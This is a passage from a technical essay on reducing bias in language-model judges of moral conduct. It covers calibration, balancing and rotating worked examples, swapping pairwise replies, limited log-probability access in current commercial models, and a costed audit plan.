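Opposite biases can also cancel out in the average. The running prompt, for instance, could make a judge stricter about deception in business and more lenient about deception among friends. If the two shifts balance across a batch, a correction based on the average removes neither.

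The order of the examples raises a similar difficulty. Gao and Gao found that reordering examples left the average log-odds almost unchanged but shifted many individual prompts substantially. Estimating a new constant for each order would correct only the part of the shift that all new cases share. On one task, judging whether a passage implies a statement, Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy after batch calibration hardly depended on the order, but individual answers may still have changed.

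Calibration also can't correct a wrong rule. If the examples lead the judge to treat all lies between friends as harmless, calibration changes only its overall strictness, and the judge keeps applying that rule. Calibration can even undo a correct lesson. Suppose a designer adds an example to show that false praise is wrong when someone will rely on it, then uses the judge on a batch of such cases. The judge correctly becomes stricter about all of them, but batch calibration treats the lower average score as bias and makes the judge more lenient again.

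Separate corrections for different groups of cases could remove some of the remaining shifts. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies this idea, called multicalibration, to judges that compare two replies. It defines groups of comparisons in which a judge may be biased. Within each group, at each level of confidence, it compares the judge's probability that a reply is better with how often people prefer that reply. The method reduced known biases and improved the judges' performance on five datasets.

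A judge of conduct would need human verdicts for every group, and the designer would have to decide which differences between groups are errors. For example, people may have good reasons to judge deception in business more harshly than deception between friends.

### What has anyone tested on a judge?

Ahmad and colleagues recommend calibration for judges whose examples lean towards approval, but they left testing it to future work. Their published results don't include the judge's log-odds, so readers can't calculate how much of the jump in approvals calibration would have removed. Even with balanced examples, the judge's verdicts on individual answers often differed from people's, so calibration might make the judge less lenient without making it much more reliable.

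Liu and colleagues' study of guard models is the closest test of calibration on a related task, but it did not vary worked examples. *TriCalRAG* (2026) uses contextual and batch calibration to check whether label bias explains a model's lopsided verdicts on computer logs, not to correct them. A designer could run the same check on a judge. If the judge's acceptance rate remains far too high after calibration, a bias toward accepting across all inputs is unlikely to be the whole cause.

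These methods also require a fixed set of answers, as *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) points out. A judge that writes its reasoning before a one-word verdict has such a set, but the examples may have influenced the reasoning. By then the verdict's probability is often close to 0 or 1, so subtracting a moderate constant will rarely change the verdict.

When a developer only needs the overall acceptance rate, a different kind of correction is possible. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a labelled calibration set to correct the total instead of each verdict. With three "Yes" examples, the video judge accepted about 94 per cent of the good longer answers and 76 per cent of the bad ones. If it accepted 86 per cent of a new batch, and its error rates stayed the same, the true share s of good answers would satisfy

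0.94s + 0.76(1 − s) = 0.86,

which gives s = 0.56. This corrects a benchmark score without access to the judge's probabilities. It doesn't show which approvals were wrong, so it is no help to a developer who uses the individual verdicts as training data.

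## What helps when the judge's probabilities are hidden?

When a model returns only text, a designer can reduce the influence of the examples by asking several times, with different examples in different orders, and combining the verdicts. This evens out biases that differ between prompts, but not a bias that all the prompts share. The evidence comes from text classification and from judges of chatbot replies, summaries and stories. No published experiment appears to have tested these remedies on a model that judges conduct.

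### What current models reveal

Calibration needs the probabilities of the answer words, and several leading models no longer provide them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they switch the model's reasoning off. Developers can switch reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

Even with reasoning off, the interface may return only the probability of the word the model wrote. Users of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 reported this in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, where requests for two or more alternatives often failed. For the novel in the running example, we would see the 0.54 for "permissible" but not the 0.18 for "impermissible", so the rescaled probability could be anything from 0.54 to 1.

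Claude Fable 5.2 adjusts how much it reasons, and developers can't turn this off. It also returns an error if a developer writes the start of its answer, which used to be a way to get an immediate verdict, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. Developers can call Claude through OpenAI's software, but requests for log-probabilities are ignored, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. Google's Gemini 3 models don't return log-probabilities either, according to a reply to J_Kvt in the Google developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*. Designers who run an open model on their own computers can still read every probability.

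A designer without access can estimate the probability by repeating a prompt and counting the verdicts. If the judge approves a case with probability p, the share of approvals in n calls has a standard error of

√( p(1 − p) / n ).

If a judge returns a verdict with probability p = 0.75, the share of 20 calls that return it has a standard error of about 0.10, and halving that error takes 80 calls. For a judge that reasons first, counting verdicts over repeated calls is more informative than the probability of the final word, because the count includes cases where the reasoning goes a different way.

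### Balancing the examples

Giving each verdict the same number of examples requires no extra calls and avoids the kind of prompt that made the video judge so lenient. It doesn't correct the judge's own bias toward one verdict or the influence of the last example. The verdicts can also still be unevenly split within a subject, as they are for business in the running prompt.

Matched pairs could fix that last problem. The designer could pair the seller who lies about the brakes with a seller who conceals the lowest price he would accept, and the woman planning the party with a woman who tells her brother she is busy to avoid him because she owes him money. Business and family would then each have one permissible and one impermissible case. Writing such pairs takes more work, and nobody appears to have tested whether they make a moral judge's verdicts steadier.

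### Rotating the order and averaging

Rotation removes the effect of position if that effect is the same for every example. Moving the first of four examples to the end three times gives four orders in which each example takes each position once. The invented pulls used earlier for the four positions were 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. Because the verdicts in the running prompt alternate, the net pull is +0.4 in two of the orders and −0.4 in the other two, so it averages zero. Rotation has to be combined with balance, because with three permissible examples and one impermissible, each would have an average pull of 0.45, and the average net pull would be 3 × 0.45 − 0.45 = 0.90 towards "permissible".

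In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested rotation on judges that score a text from 1 to 5. They changed the order in which the judge's prompt described what each score means. Across the ten orders they used, each score appeared twice in each position, so a judge with no position bias would choose each position 20 per cent of the time. On summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31.4 per cent of the time and the first 11.5 per cent. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position, choosing it 27.8 per cent of the time.

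In 8 of 12 comparisons, averaging over the ten orders brought scores closer to human ones than averaging ten readings of a single order. The gains were clearest for strongly biased judges. Random orders did about as well as the balanced ones. Three orders gave 70 per cent of the total gain and five gave 87 per cent, while repeating one order ten times gave 8 per cent. The repeats added little partly because the judges were set to give nearly the same answer each time.

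Rotation also changed which of four competing replies scored highest on 15 to 41 per cent of prompts. Some of these changes may only reflect broken ties, since whole-number scores from a single order tie more often than averages over ten orders.

Telling the judge to ignore the order left the bias almost unchanged. Adding two worked reference points, one for each end of the scale, reduced it by about a third, so examples can weaken one bias even if they introduce another. Xu and colleagues also found that offering two scores usually produced a stronger position bias than offering three. They tested scores for text quality, not verdicts on conduct, but a third verdict for cases the principle doesn't settle might also help a moral judge.

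### Searching for a good order

A designer who can't make several calls per case can look for one good order in advance. Li and colleagues needed 16 to 32 orders and 250 labelled cases for classification, which comes to 4,000 to 8,000 calls. After this search, each new case needs only one call.

*PLR* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) makes the search more efficient. Its program samples orders at random, scores them on labelled cases, and then makes orders resembling the best ones more likely in the next round. With eight examples, it raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B on five text classification tasks from 72.6 per cent, using a fixed order, to 75.8 per cent. More than half of the gain came from one task, telling subjective sentences from objective ones. Lu and colleagues' label-free method also scored 72.6 per cent.

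The search needs trusted answers because it keeps whichever order best reproduces them. If the annotators excuse every lie told out of kindness, the search will favour an order that makes the judge do the same. Using only cases on which people agree avoids this but, as with calibration, leaves few close cases, which are the ones that would show a difference between orders.

Luck also affects the scores. At 80 per cent accuracy, a score on 250 cases has a standard error of 2.5 points, so the best of 32 orders will usually look better than it is. Batorski and Swoboda make the final choice on a separate set of labelled cases. A designer also needs a third set to measure how well the chosen order works.

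### Reasoning instead of examples

Dropping the examples removes their influence, and having the judge reason may more than make up for the lost accuracy. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had small Qwen 3 models choose the better of two replies in four kinds of task: ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning problems. The table shows results for the largest model, which has four billion parameters. The averages can be calculated from the four published scores.

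| Prompt | Average accuracy | Accuracy on safety | Computation on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 79.1% | 84.2% | 1.0× |
| Seven worked examples | 83.6% | 91.7% | 7.6× |
| Detailed rubric | 84.0% | 95.3% | 1.3× |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 89.7% | 87.7% | 1.5× |

Across all four tasks, reasoning added 10.5 points and took 1.8 times the computation, while seven examples added 4.5 points and took 8.2 times. But on safety, the examples helped about twice as much as reasoning, and the rubric helped most. Jayarao and colleagues suggest that safety verdicts depend on a policy, which the rubric spells out, for instance by defining a correct refusal. Judging conduct by a written principle seems more like judging safety than solving problems. A designer should therefore try a more detailed principle along with reasoning before giving up on examples.

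Price also doesn't closely follow the amount of computation. Anthropic charges $40 per million tokens that Claude Fable 5.2 writes, but only $0.20 per million for prompt text that it has stored from an earlier call. A thousand tokens of stored examples therefore cost as much as five tokens of reasoning. Storage only saves money when prompts begin with the same text, so each new order of the examples must be stored separately.

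Reasoning reduces position bias but doesn't remove it. When Jayarao and colleagues swapped the two replies, the judge kept its verdict 91.3 per cent of the time with reasoning and 83.4 per cent without. More reasoning doesn't always help. When Xu and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to medium on stories, their measure of position bias fell from 151 to 43, but at high effort it rose to 58. Lee and colleagues sampled several written explanations for each verdict and averaged the results, which lowered agreement with people.

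A judge without examples still has its own bias toward certain verdicts and its own interpretation of a vague principle. It also loses the legitimate guidance the examples gave.

### Why swapping works for pairs

In a pairwise prompt, swapping the two replies cancels a constant lean towards one answer label. Let d be the judge's log-odds that reply X is better than reply Y based on content alone, and let b be its lean towards the label "A". The log-odds for X are d + b when X is labelled "A" and d − b when Y is, because the lean then favours Y. Their average is d.

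Lee and colleagues average probabilities instead, and the lean still can't reverse the result. Write σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) for the probability that corresponds to log-odds z. Then

average probability for X = ½ [σ(d + b) + σ(d − b)].

Since σ(d − b) = 1 − σ(b − d),

average − ½ = ½ [σ(b + d) − σ(b − d)].

The function σ always rises, so the right-hand side is positive when d is positive and negative when d is negative, whatever the lean.

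With d = 0.4 and b = 1, the two readings are σ(1.4) = 0.80 and σ(−0.6) = 0.35. Their average is about 0.58, which is on the correct side of 0.5 but slightly below the 0.60 that a judge without the lean would give. A lean of 4 would lower the average to 0.51, so even after averaging, a strong lean pulls soft labels toward 0.5.

A text-only judge that always gives its more likely answer would choose "A" both times here, once for X and once for Y. This is a tie, and it shows the designer only that the judge's lean toward "A" is stronger than its preference between X and Y. If the judge's answers vary between calls, the designer can repeat both orders and count the verdicts. But it takes about 130 calls to separate an average of 0.58 from 0.50 by two standard errors, so recording a tie is usually more sensible.

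Such ties can be common. Of the PaLM 2 models that Lee and colleagues tested on comparing summaries, the largest chose the same position in both orders for 18 per cent of pairs, and the smallest did so for 56 per cent. In these cases, the largest nearly always chose the first position and the smallest nearly always chose the second.

Swapping the two replies also cancels bias that comes from the worked examples, such as a bias towards "B" because most of the examples favour "B". It doesn't remove a preference for longer replies, because that preference favours the same reply in both orders. If the bias towards a label is b₁ in one order and b₂ in the other, averaging the log-odds leaves an error of (b₁ − b₂)/2.

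### Why an absolute verdict has no swap

An absolute judge sees one case, so there is nothing to exchange. Let v be the judge's view of the case and b its lean towards approval. A designer can reverse the question, which cancels a separate lean w towards the word "yes":

"Is this permissible?" gives log-odds of v + b + w for permissible.

"Is this impermissible?" gives log-odds of v + b − w for permissible.

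The average is v + b. Averaging removes the lean towards the word, but the lean towards the moral conclusion, b, remains because it has the same sign in both questions. A judge with v = 0.4 and b = 1 answers exactly like one with v = 1.4 and b = 0, so telling a lenient judge from a more acceptable case requires outside evidence, such as human verdicts.

The designer could ask the judge whether the novel's false praise is worse than some reference case, then ask again with the two in the opposite order. These comparisons give a ranking of cases, but someone still has to decide which reference case marks the limit of what is permissible.

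### A lean that every prompt shares

Averaging over draws has the same weakness. For prompt j, the judge's log-odds are v + c + eⱼ, where c is the lean common to all the prompts and eⱼ is the shift from that particular set and order. Averaging over k prompts gives

v + c + (e₁ + … + eₖ) / k.

If the individual shifts are independent and average zero, the spread of the last term shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, but the common lean c stays the same size. This lean may come from the model's tendency to approve, or from a pool of examples in which three quarters are approvals.

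Majority votes can even make a shared lean worse. If each of five prompts independently gives the wrong verdict on a case 30 per cent of the time, their majority is wrong only 16 per cent of the time. But if a shared lean raises each prompt's error rate to 60 per cent, the majority of five is wrong 68 per cent of the time, and the majority of nine 73 per cent.

A model trained on the verdicts will also learn the judge's lean. Suppose many similar lies deserve a 0.38 probability of being judged acceptable (log-odds of −0.5), and a lean of 1 raises the labels to 0.62 (log-odds of 0.5). More labels with the same lean would only train the model more firmly to accept such lies. Lee and colleagues warn that training on AI feedback may pass the judge's biases to the new model and amplify them.

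The harm from this lean depends on how the developer uses the verdicts. If the developer keeps only approved replies, a lenient judge lets bad ones into the training data. If the probability of approval serves as the reward, the lean also shrinks the difference in reward between borderline and good replies. Two replies with log-odds of 0 and 2 have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.88. A lean that adds 2 to the log-odds raises these to 0.88 and 0.98, which removes most of the incentive to write the better reply. A lean that favours one subject or style does more damage, because it changes which reply earns the higher reward.

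Developers could draw a new balanced set of examples for each case, much as Bai and colleagues drew a new principle for each comparison. This requires no extra calls to the judge. Individual labels would be no more accurate, but the shifts from different sets would partly cancel over the whole training set, whereas a single prompt could bias the labels in a shared direction.

### An audit of the running prompt

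The following plan uses only text verdicts. It needs 200 new cases like those the judge will face, each with verdicts from at least two people. It is much smaller than the crossed experiment described earlier because it keeps the wording of the principle fixed.

The designer asks four other people to each write two permissible and two impermissible examples, which makes five balanced sets including the original. The designer also makes two uneven sets from the original, one with three permissible examples by replacing the car case with the magician, and one with three impermissible examples by replacing the poker case with a forged reference.

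| What to run | Calls per case | Calls for 200 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Principle without examples, twice | 2 | 400 |
| Five balanced sets, four rotations each | 20 | 4,000 |
| Original prompt, once more | 1 | 200 |
| Two uneven sets, four rotations each | 8 | 1,600 |
| Total | 31 | 6,200 |

If each call uses a 250-token prompt and the judge writes 500 tokens of reasoning and verdict, the audit costs about $136 with Claude Fable 5.2, and the human verdicts will probably cost more.

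For every prompt, the designer should report the acceptance rate, the rate of wrongful approvals and the rate of wrongful rejections. Comparing the two runs of the original prompt shows how many verdicts flip by chance. Without that figure, flip rates between rotations of one set, or between different sets in the same rotation, are hard to interpret. If a set with uneven labels shifts the acceptance rate by more than the balanced sets differ from one another, label balance is the likely cause. Reporting these rates separately for business, family and other subjects will show whether opposite shifts cancel out in the total.

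The designer can also use the 20 balanced readings of each case to decide which cases to send to people. One possible rule is to accept the judge's verdict only if at least 16 readings agree. If the judge were evenly split on a case and the readings were independent, this rule would accept a verdict only about 1 per cent of the time. But readings from the same set may not be independent. If the judge always gave the same verdict in every rotation of a set, there would be only five independent readings, and the rule would accept a verdict on an evenly split case 38 per cent of the time. The designer should therefore also send people any case on which the sets' majorities differ, which reduces that figure to 6 per cent.

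People should also check some of the unanimous verdicts, because a bias shared by every prompt also produces agreement. If they review 60 randomly chosen unanimous approvals and reject none, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the unanimous approvals are wrong. If they reject many, more draws won't help, and the designer needs to change the principle or the model.
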